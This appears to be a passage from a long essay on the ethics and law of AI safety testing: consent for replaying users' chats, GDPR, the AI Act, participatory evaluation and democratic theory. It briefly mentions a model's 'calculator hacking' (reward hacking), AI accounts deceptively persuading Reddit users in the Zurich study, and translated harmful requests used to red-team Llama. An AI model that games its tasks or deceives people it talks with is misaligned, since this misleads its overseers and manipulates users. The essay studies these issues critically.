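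Most importantly for safety tests, every vignette described chats going to some organisation. None described the chatbot's own provider keeping them for testing, and people may judge that case differently. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences that a model had made about them from their own ChatGPT histories. The participants were generally comfortable with the provider making and using such inferences, but markedly less comfortable with advertisers or outside apps doing so. A study of 18 people is too small to overturn a survey of 300, but the two results are compatible if users care mainly about whether their data stays with the company they are already talking to, and less about which outsider receives it.

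Supporters of consent can fairly reply that surveys don't settle rights. If most people didn't mind strangers reading their letters, the minority who did would still have a claim to privacy. The survey does affect the practical case for consent. A developer that replays chats secretly would probably upset people more than one that announces it, but also asking for consent might not reassure them much more.

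### What consent costs in accuracy

Developers sometimes suggest that strict consent would ruin their tests. WildChat allows a rough check, because its contributors opted in. Forecasts from WildChat are off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. If a failure really occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast from WildChat would be about 24 if too high or about 4 if too low, and one from private data would be about 17 or about 6.

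The forecasts from donated chats were still useful. Williams and colleagues found that they correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Two of the same researchers report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) that WildChat also drew out calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at close to the real rate. Forecasts from donated chats were least accurate for failures tied to agents and tools, where the raw errors were about 37 times larger than for other categories.

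Any of several differences besides consent could have made the WildChat forecasts worse, so the gap between 2.44 and 1.75 doesn't measure the effect of requiring consent. The WildChat conversations date from two to three years before the tests. Contributors were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on another website, and people have since found many new uses for chatbots. About two thirds of the conversations that Sheahan and Carroll sampled had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. People who donate chats for publication may also hold back more than people who would only let a company run a private test, so WildChat could overstate the effect of requiring consent for that reason too.

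OpenAI's private data came only from users who had left the setting on, so the comparison is between an old opt-in sample and a recent opt-out one. A developer could get a much cleaner answer by asking a random group of current users for explicit permission, forecasting from those who agree, and checking the result against a forecast from the usual sample, because the chats would be the same age and come from the same product. None of the published comparisons does this.

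Better consent can also come with more exposure. Anyone can now read what WildChat's contributors wrote, though they made a real choice to share it. Ines's message may never leave the company's systems, even though she made no such choice.

### Two uses of one Reddit forum

Two experiments on persuasion illustrate the difference between using people's words and using people as test subjects. Both involved r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to change their mind.

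OpenAI's system cards for o1 and o3-mini describe a test built from the forum's posts. OpenAI collected posts along with persuasive human replies and had its models write their own replies. Human evaluators rated how persuasive each reply was without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. The models scored at around the 80th to 90th percentile of the human writers. The forum's members were not sent the models' replies, and nobody asked them for permission. OpenAI has a licensing deal with Reddit, but it told the news site TechCrunch that the test was unrelated to the deal.

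Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used AI-run accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on the forum itself and counted how often members changed their minds. The accounts didn't disclose that an AI was writing. Some claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first guessed the member's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. In their instructions to that model, the researchers falsely wrote that the users had given informed consent.

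The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it was over. In April 2025 the moderators informed the members and complained to the university. They objected to the deception and the profiling, said that the experiment broke the forum's rules on AI content, and asked the university to stop publication. The researchers answered that asking for consent would have spoiled the experiment and that they had checked every comment before posting it. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities before such studies. But it judged that the risks were minimal and that a ban on publication would be disproportionate. After the outcry, the researchers decided not to publish.

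The moderators themselves pointed to OpenAI's test as evidence that researchers could study persuasion without experimenting on people who hadn't agreed. So the people who protested hardest about Zurich saw copying posts into a closed test as the acceptable alternative. (Moderators are volunteers, and nobody elected them to speak for the forum's millions of members.)

When a ChatGPT conversation is replayed, Ines never sees the new model's reply, so it can't deceive or upset her. The same was true of forum members in OpenAI's Reddit test, and that mattered most to the moderators. But Ines wrote in private, while forum members post in public to start an argument, so there is a stronger case for asking her consent than for asking theirs. The case is still much weaker than it was for the people in the Zurich experiment.

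### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a company to have one of six legal grounds for using personal data, and consent is only one of them. The European Data Protection Board, a body of national regulators, stresses in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that none of the six ranks above the others. Consent requires a clear affirmative act, so a setting that is on by default doesn't count as consent. A developer with such a setting would normally have to rely on "legitimate interest" instead.

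The EDPB applies the three-step test for legitimate interest to AI models. The company must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest. It must need the data to pursue that interest, meaning that no less intrusive method would work as well. And the interests and rights of the people whose data it uses must not outweigh the company's interest.

The first step should be easy to meet, because the regulators give developing a conversational assistant as an example of a legitimate interest. The WildChat comparison has some bearing on the second step. If donated chats produced equally good forecasts, a company would struggle to show that it needed private ones. At present, it can point out that forecasts from donated chats are less accurate, whatever the reason.

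The third step depends heavily on what people could reasonably expect when they handed over the data. According to the EDPB, a line in a privacy policy doesn't establish such an expectation by itself. The EDPB also cites a 2023 judgment against Meta, in which the EU's Court of Justice doubted that "product improvement" could outweigh users' interests, given the scale of Meta's processing and what its users could expect. A developer that de-identifies chats and uses them only to count failures would have a better argument than Meta did, but it would still have to justify its own use of the data.

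A separate rule, purpose limitation, requires a company to collect data for specific, stated purposes and not reuse it for an incompatible one. Whether a new purpose is compatible depends on, among other things, its link to the old one, the sensitivity of the data and the safeguards. Opinion 28/2024 doesn't analyse compatibility, so it leaves open whether testing a future model is compatible with answering Ines's message. Naming safety testing as a purpose when the company collects the message mostly avoids this problem, which is a good reason to include it on the settings page.

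When a company relies on legitimate interest, people have a right to object under the GDPR. Ines must give reasons connected with her own situation, and the company can continue if it shows compelling grounds that override them. An unconditional opt-out, which requires no reasons, goes further than this right, and the EDPB lists it among the measures that can help a company pass the third step. Once the company has cut the link between Ines and her message, it may be unable to find and remove the message. The regulators suggest leaving a reasonable period between collecting a dataset and using it, so that people can object while an objection still has some effect.

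The GDPR prohibits processing health information, such as the mention of multiple sclerosis in Ines's message, unless a special exception applies. Explicit consent is the most obvious exception. The EDPB cites a ruling that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at that point, one sensitive item without an exception is enough to prohibit processing the whole dataset. This prohibition is probably the strongest legal argument for the consent view, although the regulators mention the problem without working through it.

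None of these rules apply if the data is no longer personal, which requires that nobody can identify the person by any means they are reasonably likely to use. Removing names often isn't enough. The law firm Lewis Silkin explains in *Digital Rulebook* (2026) that, after a recent Court of Justice ruling, the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another that has no realistic way to identify anyone. A developer that keeps the original chats could probably match a distinctive message to the account it came from, so the test copy would remain personal data for the developer. It might not be personal data for an outside auditor who received only that copy. The company also needs a legal ground for de-identifying the chats, because it is handling personal data while it does so.

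### The AI Act's rule on real-world tests

The EU's AI Act contains a consent rule that seems to fit this dispute closely. Article 60 allows companies to test certain systems in real-world conditions before putting them on the market. Article 61, which Springlex reproduces in *Article 61 Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions*, requires freely given informed consent from participants before they take part. According to the text on the site of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the company must also explain how participants can have the system's decisions reversed or disregarded, date and document their consent, and give them a copy.

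Replaying old chats almost certainly falls outside this rule. According to the European Commission's *Recital 141*, the regime is for high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act, such as software for hiring or for deciding on welfare benefits, and a general chatbot isn't normally one of them. The Act also defines real-world testing as testing outside a laboratory or other simulated environment, whereas deployment simulation is a simulation. Article 61 protects people who participate in a test, and Ines doesn't participate when her old message is replayed.

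The Act thus makes roughly the same distinction as the Reddit moderators, between exposing people to a system and using records of them. A company that tested an unreleased hiring tool on real applicants would need their consent. If it ran the tool on last year's applications and nobody acted on the results, only data-protection law would protect the applicants.

### The amendments of 2026

Data-protection law may soon become more favorable to developers. One part of the "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital law, postpones deadlines in the AI Act and has been in force since July 2026, as the German news site KIberblick reports in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The part that changes the GDPR is still a proposal. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). KIberblick expects the European Parliament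 to adopt its position in February 2027, after which the two must agree on a text.

The Council wants a new article, 88 bis, that would let companies rely on legitimate interest to process personal data when they develop and operate AI. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, the privacy group noyb says this would presume that AI companies have an overriding interest and would cover chats that people typed years ago. The European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* interprets the article more mildly, as mostly putting into law what the EDPB already accepts. The three steps would remain, but lawmakers would already have settled part of what each company now has to prove.

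Reports also differ on whether the Council would narrow the definition of personal data, as noyb claims. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council keeps the existing definition and adds rules on data without direct identifiers. Both could be right in a sense, because the added rules might in practice mean that the law no longer covers some data. There would also be a new exception for using sensitive data to develop AI, with safeguards that the Council has strengthened, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. If that exception survives the negotiations, it could greatly weaken the argument from Ines's mention of multiple sclerosis.

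### Limits of consent

Even if the law required explicit consent for every replayed message, Ines would still have no say over the definition of emotional reliance. She might try to consent only if the graders fail any reply that offers to keep her company without mentioning her brother, but no company could run a test under thousands of such conditions, each set by a different user. Users who refused together might win a better definition, but they would need an organisation to bargain for them.

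Her brother is in a worse position, because even a perfect consent form would ask only Ines. To ask him, the company would have to identify him, which would undo the de-identification, and then tell him that his sister had written about his illness. It could instead discard every message that mentions someone else's health, which would protect him but also remove many conversations about caring for relatives or avoiding them.

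Refusals could distort the sample in a similar way. People who tell a chatbot their most private troubles have far more reason to refuse than someone who asks for a pasta recipe. Even with valid consent for every message it replays, a company might therefore test emotional reliance mainly with messages from people who were never likely to develop it.

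## The view that affected people make the tests more accurate

Supporters of this view claim that tests are more accurate when affected people help build them. For example, someone who has spent a winter talking to a chatbot instead of her family may know things about emotional reliance that a developer would never think to test. Supporters say this is reason enough for the developer to want her help, and they leave open whether the company owes her anything.

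Matias and Price (2025) make the fullest case that involving affected communities can improve the science, especially when evaluators work with lived-experience experts, people who know a harm from having been exposed to it. Their paper is *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*. J. Nathan Matias founded the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, and Megan Price directs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that applies statistics to human rights violations. In HRDAG's *The Data are Clear*, Price writes that many scientists and AI developers think involving affected communities is ethically right but hesitate because they fear it will make the science worse.

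### Where outsiders can improve an evaluation

Matias and Price name five parts of an evaluation that public involvement can improve. In the first, which they call equipoise, people who disagree or don't know what to do commit to a shared process and agree to accept its result. An online summary of *How public involvement can improve the science of AI* gives truth commissions as an example, including HRDAG's work in Guatemala and Colombia, where parties with opposed interests had to accept the same evidence. Before a loneliness test runs, a developer and a group of users could similarly agree on what result would count as a problem. OpenAI's preregistration had a related purpose, but it committed only OpenAI's own researchers.

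The second part is measurement, which can go wrong when, for example, a hospital adopts AI to improve patients' health but tracks costs because they are easy to count. HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* points out that costs can fall while health gets worse, for instance because patients stop going to the doctor or doctors stop ordering important screening tests. The hospital's figures would then indicate success, and patients and nurses would be the first to notice the problem.

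HRDAG's own case concerns complaints against the Chicago police. For years the department published only its own summaries. After a judge ordered it to release the full text in 2020, the Invisible Institute, a Chicago journalism organisation, recruited hundreds of volunteers to read and categorise the complaints. Researchers then trained a model on the volunteers' categories and used it to sort the rest. HRDAG reports that when volunteers classified a complaint as sexual assault or rape, the police had often described it as something more routine, such as an inappropriate search. A model trained on the police summaries would have learned to repeat the error, and it would have scored well on a test that used those summaries as the correct answers.

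The third part is explanation, which means working out why a system behaves as it does. For example, participants in a field experiment on Reddit (unrelated to the Zurich one) helped to test hypotheses about the site's recommendation algorithm. The experiment produced a theory of how people's fact-checking changes what the algorithm does. Engineers who studied only the code would probably have missed this effect, because it depends on how readers behave.

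Matias and Price's example for inference, drawing general conclusions from data, is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores families in a Pennsylvania county's child welfare system by risk. The tool's original evaluation relied on AUC, the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen family in which the predicted event happened than to one in which it didn't. Because AUC pools all families, it can be high even if the ranking errors fall mostly on one group. HRDAG and the American Civil Liberties Union reanalysed the tool and found a bias against Black families that the original evaluation had not revealed.

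The fifth part is interpretation. When researchers discuss their findings with the community they studied, members can point out a change to the platform halfway through, or another event whose effects the researchers would otherwise have attributed to their experiment.

These cases show that involvement can help, but Matias and Price chose them as illustrations, mostly from their own work. The Chicago case is the most convincing because the volunteers' categories can be compared with the official ones. Statisticians and civil liberties specialists also took part in the Allegheny reanalysis, so it is harder to say how much the affected families contributed.

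### Defining a harm and measuring it

It may seem strange to ask people without technical training to help with a scientific measurement. Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026), in *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, answer this with a distinction from the social sciences between defining a concept and building a measure of it. For emotional reliance, the work would have three steps:

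1. Decide what counts. For example, does a reply fail if it offers company but never mentions other people?
2. Turn the definition into instructions for a grader, and check that the grader follows them.
3. Apply the instructions to thousands of replies and count the failures.

Ines can contribute to the first step without understanding the other two. She knows whether a sentence like "I'm always here for you" would make it easier to avoid calling her brother. But researchers often go straight from a word like "toxicity" to a scoring tool. The definition then exists only inside the tool, where people without technical training can't easily find or dispute it.

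Nguyen and colleagues tried the first step with 23 adults in six workshops in New York. The participants examined an existing definition of "erasure", which covers language that disempowers social groups by treating them, or their needs, as more alike than they are. They wrote their own examples, sorted borderline sentences and then criticised the definition. They mostly agreed with it but wanted finer distinctions. For example, they thought a notice limiting an event to women was exclusion, but became erasure if it also told trans women to make their own spaces, because that implied trans women weren't women.

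The participants also found a gap in the definition. It covers individual statements, but some participants saw erasure in repetition. In one scenario, a system kept writing love stories about heterosexual couples without asking what the user wanted. No single story is objectionable, so even an accurate grader would pass them all if it read one story at a time. Engineers would have to compare many outputs to detect the problem.

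The study revised the definition but didn't use it to measure anything, so it can't show that the revised version would produce better measurements. Eleven of the 23 participants also used AI professionally, some of them as AI researchers or software engineers, which makes the workshops a weaker test of what people outside the field can contribute.

### Raters who see the same reply differently

Even when people agree on a definition, someone has to apply it. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, studied how much the verdict depends on who applies it. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through an online panel. Each person read five responses that a model without safety filters had written to prompts about gender, and rated them on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional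 awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. They collected 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses, with about three raters per response. Raters of the same response gave different scores in about 85% of cases.

Some of the disagreement followed group lines:

| Raters | Compared with | How their ratings differed |
|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity 18% lower, stereotypical bias 20.9% lower |
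| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity 27.9% higher, emotional awareness 27% higher |
| Black participants | White participants | Sensitivity 58% higher, emotional awareness 44% higher |
| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpfulness 40.6% lower |

The percentages come from an ordinal regression, a method for ranked answers, so they probably describe the odds of giving a higher rating, not the size of the rating. If so, when half of women rate a response above a certain point on the toxicity scale, about 45% of men would too. This difference is modest, but it could easily change the verdict on a borderline response.

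People within each group also disagreed about toxicity. Agreement within the groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, so one woman on a panel can't represent women in general. Ali and colleagues also recorded people's demographics but not their experiences. Because the prompts concerned gender, the comparison between men and women probably comes closest to comparing people with different exposure to the harm.

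In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) draw on this evidence in a review of 210 benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. They argue that systematic disagreement between groups about what is harmful is "signal, not noise", because it reveals whose values a test favours. (Two of the researchers worked on both papers, so the review isn't independent support.) They recommend that benchmark creators state whose values informed their definition of harm. In 79% of the benchmarks they reviewed, the main or only result was a pass or fail rate, which doesn't show who disagreed with the verdicts.

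### How a majority vote can hide a failure

Suppose ten people judge this invented reply to Ines: "You don't have to call your brother tonight. I'm always here, and I never get tired of you." Seven have never relied on a chatbot for company, and they pass the reply because they find it kind. The other three once withdrew from their friends in favour of a chatbot, and they fail it because they remember how sentences like that affected them. If the result is decided by majority vote, the reply is recorded as a pass, with no sign that three people failed it.

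Now suppose that 40 of 1,000 replies contain something similar, that the raters split the same way on each, and that all ten pass the other 960. The majority vote gives a failure rate of zero. Averaging the votes gives 1.2%, because three of the ten raters fail 4% of the replies. Counting a reply as a failure whenever most of the exposed raters fail it gives 4%. The developer could truthfully publish any of these figures from the same ratings.

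Hiring more raters wouldn't solve this. If the three dissenters had merely misread the reply, a larger panel would rightly outvote them. But a thousand raters in the same proportions would split 700 to 300 and pass the reply again. And if 3% of people had been through this kind of withdrawal, a random panel of ten would include none of them about 74% of the time.

The three dissenters could still be wrong. A bad experience might lead them to see manipulation in ordinary warmth, and a model that avoided every sentence they disliked might seem cold to everyone else. But a developer who sees only the majority verdict won't know there is a disagreement to investigate.

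Ali and colleagues tested the effect of discarding disagreement in training, though not in evaluation. They trained seven models further on the toxicity ratings, combining the ratings in several ways, and measured how far the models' toxicity scores fell. Keeping every rating lowered the score by 0.242, averaging the ratings for each response by 0.229, majority vote by 0.158, and using a single rater's score for each response by 0.146. Averaging also leaves one score per response, so having more data can't explain its advantage over using a single rater. The advantage might come from cancelling out careless ratings rather than from preserving a minority's insight.

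Using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to score the trained models is also a problem. It rated models trained on White raters' feedback as slightly more emotionally aware than those trained on Black raters' feedback. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but we can't tell from that figure whose idea of emotional awareness the experts shared. If two groups disagree about what emotional awareness is, scores based on one idea of it can't show which group's feedback is better.

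### Rubrics written with the people depicted

Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, built an automatic grader from affected people's definition of an acceptable image. They worked with ten blind or partially sighted people in the UK, nine people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. In hour-long online workshops, each group discussed AI-generated images and photographs of two objects from its own culture, such as a guide cane, a Mridangam drum or a Chundan Vallam racing boat. Participants said which pictures they would accept as a public depiction of the object and why. The researchers turned these reasons into a rubric for each object, a list of yes-or-no criteria, all of which an image had to meet.

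To see what the participants had added, the researchers asked GPT-4o to write rubrics for the same objects. Its rubric for a braille notetaker, a device for writing and reading notes by touch, required a display that gives visual feedback. Its Mridangam rubric left out the black circle on the drumhead that gives the drum its tone. For the Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala, the model's rubric largely matched the community's. The participants therefore added more for objects that GPT-4o described poorly.

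Some of the participants' contributions were preferences rather than corrections. Real braille notetakers can have either a braille or an ordinary keyboard, so more knowledge would not have led a model to choose one over the other. The blind participants wanted pictures to show the braille keyboard, partly because they were campaigning for public investment in accessible technology.

When a researcher applied the rubrics by hand, their labels matched the participants' majority verdict for more than 80% of the workshop images. This is weak evidence, because the researchers had built the rubrics from those same verdicts. They then collected 300 new images and compared a researcher's labels with GPT-4o's labels, which were based on the same rubrics. The two agreed on 78 to 88% of the images, depending on the object.

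Those figures are less impressive than they look, because most of the images were bad. The researcher accepted only 8% of the braille notetaker images, so a grader that rejected every image would have agreed with the researcher 92% of the time, compared with 82% for GPT-4o. Rejecting every image would have done at least as well as GPT-4o for five of the six objects, all except the guide cane. GPT-4o's agreement was 98% on whether a cane was white but only 39% on whether a braille cell was valid. Many of the criteria it applied badly were ones that participants considered highly important. The participants improved the definition, but grading with GPT-4o lost part of that improvement. A newer model might do better.

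The researchers also left out criteria on which participants strongly disagreed, such as whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape. They acknowledge that this risks reproducing dominant views. A rubric can therefore exclude the views of a minority within the affected community, much as a majority vote among raters does.

### Extending the list of harms

A test can find only the harms it was designed to look for. Yu and colleagues classify 170 of their 210 benchmarks as testing known risks, mostly with predetermined triggers. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) uses this limit to argue that red-teaming still needs people, contrary to a popular claim that automation has made them dispensable. Gaikwad accepts that automated attackers now find more failures than human ones on standard benchmarks, at lower cost. But automation searches a fixed list of harms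 efficiently and doesn't find harms missing from the list. To find those, developers need evaluators who know the places and languages in which people will use the system.

He supports this with precedents from other fields. Cryptographers judged systems by their mathematics until a 1993 survey of cash machine fraud traced almost all of it to faulty implementation and human error in procedures. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on light-skinned people. In 2020 researchers reported that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. The tests in both fields were sound for what they covered. These precedents support bringing in outsiders more strongly than they support bringing in affected people, because the newcomers who broadened cryptography were researchers with other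 technical backgrounds, not bank customers who had lost money.

In a small test, Gaikwad also gave an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 75 harmful requests in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A second model labeled none of the responses to the English requests unsafe, but 35 of the 375 responses to the translated ones (9.3%). If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 800 tries, although that calculation treats the five translations of each request as unrelated. No speakers of the languages checked the labels, and Gaikwad describes the experiment as an existence proof.

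The experiment supports his warning about English-only tests, but not the claim that only outsiders can widen the list. He took the requests from an existing benchmark and tried them in new languages, so he did not discover a new harm, and he did it entirely with software. OpenAI's audit is another partial counterexample to that claim, because its automated search would have found calculator hacking before anyone had named it. A developer would still have to think of testing in Yoruba, and Yoruba speakers are more likely to suggest that.

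Gaikwad says he would be wrong if, for example, an automated attacker restricted to an English-centred list found harms specific to other cultures as often as evaluators from those cultures did. That experiment seems feasible and would be more informative than further translations.

### Subjectivity, small groups and cost

According to the abstract on the Social Science Research Council's site, Matias and Price address common concerns about whether participatory research produces general knowledge and whether it is subjective, reliable and practical.

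Affected people bring their own histories and interests to a rating, as critics who call their participation subjective point out. But developers can't avoid subjectivity by leaving them out, because whoever writes the grader's instructions has to make the same kind of judgement. Reporting each group's verdicts separately is better, because readers can then see how much the result depends on the raters. Separate reporting doesn't show which group is right, though supporters of participation sometimes write as though it does.

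The objection about generality is harder to answer. Johnson and colleagues warn that their guide cane rubric might not suit blind people in Tanzania, and admit their method can't cover the thousands of communities that a general-purpose model serves. They suggest letting a model draft a rubric and asking a few community members to check it, then working more closely with the communities whose drafts are badly wrong. A developer's definition also comes from a small group in one place, and applying it to everyone doesn't make it more general.

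The direct costs are small. Nguyen and colleagues paid 23 people $75 each, or $1,725 in total. Johnson and colleagues paid their British participants £75 and their Indian participants 500 rupees (less than £5). Researchers' time costs far more, but one definition can be used for many model releases. Having affected people rate each new model's replies would be much more expensive.

### Whether experts or simulations could replace them

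A developer could also look to professionals for the same knowledge. A therapist who has treated fifty people for dependence on a chatbot has seen a wider range of cases than any one of those patients. *Who should I involve in my research and why?*, a 2021 article on health research, partly supports this point. It recommends involving the people whose experience gives them the most relevant knowledge, which may mean patients, carers, members of the public or health professionals. It also argues that researchers who lack such knowledge miss important information or make wrong assumptions. But a therapist meets only people who seek help, and may never hear what kept the others from seeking it. The accuracy argument therefore favours whoever knows more about the question being tested, and for some questions that will be experts rather than affected people.

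A language model that plays the affected person would be the cheapest substitute for consulting real people. A system called Panelyze does something like this for medical research, using Anthropic's Claude to simulate panels of patients. Its creators present it as a first step before researchers consult real people. In *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?*, Lammons, Wallis and colleagues (2026) call it a category error to treat such output as a proxy for lived experience. The four writers, three professionals who organise patient involvement and a member of the public, argue that models produce text from patterns in training data, which may misrepresent exactly the groups that researchers find hard to reach.

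Their article makes an argument without testing it, and part of it concerns respect for patients more than accuracy. The braille notetaker example partly supports their worry about accuracy, since a model that portrays blind people as wanting a screen would simulate them badly. The saree rubric suggests that simulations may be adequate for topics people have written a lot about. Dependence on chatbots is recent, and those who suffer from it may not write about it publicly, so models probably simulate them badly for now, as in the notetaker example.

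### The comparison nobody has made

Supporters have shown that affected people notice things others miss and give different ratings from other people. They haven't shown in a controlled comparison that a test built with affected people predicts real harm better than one built without them. Price's claim that "the data are clear" is therefore too strong.

Comparing tests written with and without affected people would require a measure of harm that neither test had defined. Two teams with equal budgets could each write a test for emotional reliance, one with people who had become dependent on a chatbot and one without. The developer could then prepare two versions of a model, one that passed both tests and one that passed only the test written without dependent people, and randomly assign them to consenting users. Six months later, researchers would ask those users how often they saw their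 friends and family. If users of the version that passed both tests were less isolated, the dependent people's criteria would have identified a real harm that the other test missed. If researchers found no difference in a study large enough to detect one that mattered, involving affected people in that test would need a justification other than accuracy.

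## The view that affected people are owed a share in the decision

Supporters of the fourth view think the developer would owe people who had depended on a chatbot a share in writing the test even if this comparison found no difference. Similarly, a court has to hear both parties even if the judge could have reached the right verdict from the case file alone, because the parties have to live with the verdict.

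Every evaluation standard includes a choice about risk. A developer that accepts 32 replies encouraging an unhealthy attachment in every 100,000 has decided how much harm other people will bear for the sake of a product that is useful in other ways. On this view, even if the number is sensible, the people who bear the harm are wronged simply because they had no part in choosing it. A workshop whose advice the company can ignore would not be enough, so supporters of this view argue that affected people should have at least a right to co-decide.

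The view that affected people are owed a share in the decision needs a reason why the developer owes it to these people in particular. Writers on democracy and on data offer three: the decision affects them, they live under its rules, or they contributed to the test.

### The all-affected principle

In political philosophy, the boundary problem is the question of who should take part in which decision. One answer, the all-affected principle, goes back to a maxim of Roman law. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, explains that the principle is appealing because people who have a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives can govern themselves together and reduce the risks they face, while those without a say are likely to face forces they can barely control.

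Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, reaches the principle by a longer route:

1. A democracy needs some principle for deciding who votes. It can't find one by voting, because that vote would already need voters.
2. Most electorates consist of people who share a territory or a history. This is reasonable because such people usually affect one another's interests.
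3. But some people who share a territory or a history don't affect one another, and some people who share neither do.
4. So interlinked interests are the real basis for an electorate, and everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.

A government fishing quota, for example, binds only the country's own fishermen but also affects foreign ones, so Goodin would give both a say. In the loneliness test, the principle gives a say to Ines, her brother and the teenager on Temporary Chat. It gives no special claim to people whose chats the developer replays.

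Goodin thinks the most common version of the principle, which includes everyone a decision actually affects, is incoherent. Suppose a developer must choose between a model that ends conversations about self-harm after giving a helpline number and one that keeps talking. Each choice would affect somewhat different people, so nobody could know who was entitled to vote until the vote was over. Goodin therefore includes everyone whom any of the possible outcomes would affect. *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (Owen, 2012) defends the "actually affected" version against this argument. For a safety test, Goodin's version is easier to use, because a developer can ask whom each draft definition might help or harm before adopting one.

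### The all-subjected principle

A rival answer gives the vote to the people who must obey. The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote in 1979 that anyone who lives under a government's laws has "an unqualified right" to belong to the demos, the body of people who rule. Goodin and Arrhenius, who quote him in a chapter of Bowman's *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022), connect the principle with Rousseau's and Kant's idea of autonomy. The argument can be put in three steps:

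1. Autonomous people give laws to themselves.
2. Someone who must obey a law without any vote on it is living under a law that other people made.
3. So all the people who would be subject to a law, and only they, should have a vote on it.

Developers' terms of use forbid certain requests, and a company can close a user's account for breaking them. The principle that people should have a say in the rules that bind them supports giving users a say over those terms. But an evaluation standard mainly constrains the engineers and the graders. Goodin and Arrhenius raise the same problem using the example of a pollution law, which binds the polluters and not the people who drink the water. Read strictly, the principle would let only the polluters vote on that law, and it would give no one outside the company a say in a safety test.

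A looser reading of the all-subjected principle might include users, though it is hard to call them subjected to a safety test. If the test's standard counts every frank exchange about self-harm as a failure, the developer will train the model to refuse such exchanges, and users will live with that restriction. But a chatbot's refusal neither legally binds users nor coerces them. Andrić (2020) examines these two definitions of subjection and argues that both give the wrong verdict in some cases. Goodin and Arrhenius observe that when people try to say who is "significantly" subject to a legal system, they soon start talking about how much its laws affect someone. Their *Enfranchising all subjected* (2024) proposes treating the all-subjected principle as a subset of the all-affected one, which seems right for safety tests.

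In the discussion of subjection, a person's claim to a say depends partly on how long they live under the rules. A tourist has to obey South African law for two weeks but gets no vote, while someone who spends six months of every year there has a much better claim to one. In the same way, Ines, who talks to the chatbot most evenings, is subject to its maker's choices far more than the man who wanted a pasta recipe.

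### Data as labour

The argument from contribution comes from economics. Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2017), in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, object that companies treat user data as capital, which the companies create by observing willing people. They want society to treat it, at least partly, as work that the users have done. Two of the five researchers, Jaron Lanier and Glen Weyl, were at Microsoft at the time, and Lanier had proposed the idea in a 2013 book. Their argument is roughly this:

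1. Users help to create the data from which technology companies profit.
2. A few large companies buy most of this data (economists call such a market a monopsony), so they can keep its price low. In practice they treat it as free, and users can't negotiate.
3. People whose work creates value should be able to bargain for a share of it.
4. So users should be able to bargain with the companies, and they need to do it collectively, because one user has no bargaining power.

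In *Should we treat data as labor?*, a Brookings Institution commentary on their paper, the researchers describe "data labor unions" that could call a strike or certify the quality of members' data. They also suggest laws that give users ownership of their data, and perhaps a minimum data wage. Users already receive free services in return for their data, but the researchers doubt that this is the best possible exchange.

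This argument concludes that people are owed money. OpenAI could meet that demand by paying Ines two dollars for her message, without giving her any say in how emotional reliance is defined. To show that she is also owed a say, supporters need the further premise that people who contribute work may bargain over how it is used. Industrial unions bargained over conditions as well as wages, and Gardels reports in *Data As Labor* that Weyl and Matt Prewitt draw this parallel, with people organising both to capture a fair share of the value and to set the terms. The premise is plausible for the replay of one's own chats, but weaker for the limit on failures, because a car workers' union doesn't normally claim the right to decide how safe the car must be for its passengers.

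### Who would get a say in a self-harm test

Suppose a developer is writing a test for harmful replies about self-harm. Everyone agrees that a reply encouraging self-harm fails, but they disagree about a reply that gives a helpline number and then ends the conversation. Some consider that reply safe, and others consider it abandonment.

Marek, Dana and Sofia are hypothetical people. Marek, a novelist, once asked the chatbot for help with a scene in which a character hurts herself. He left the data setting on, and the developer has selected his chat for replay. Dana has never used a chatbot, but her closest friend relies on one when she feels the urge to hurt herself. Sofia has hurt herself in the past and talks to the chatbot about it. She switched off the data setting because she didn't want the developer to use those messages for anything else.

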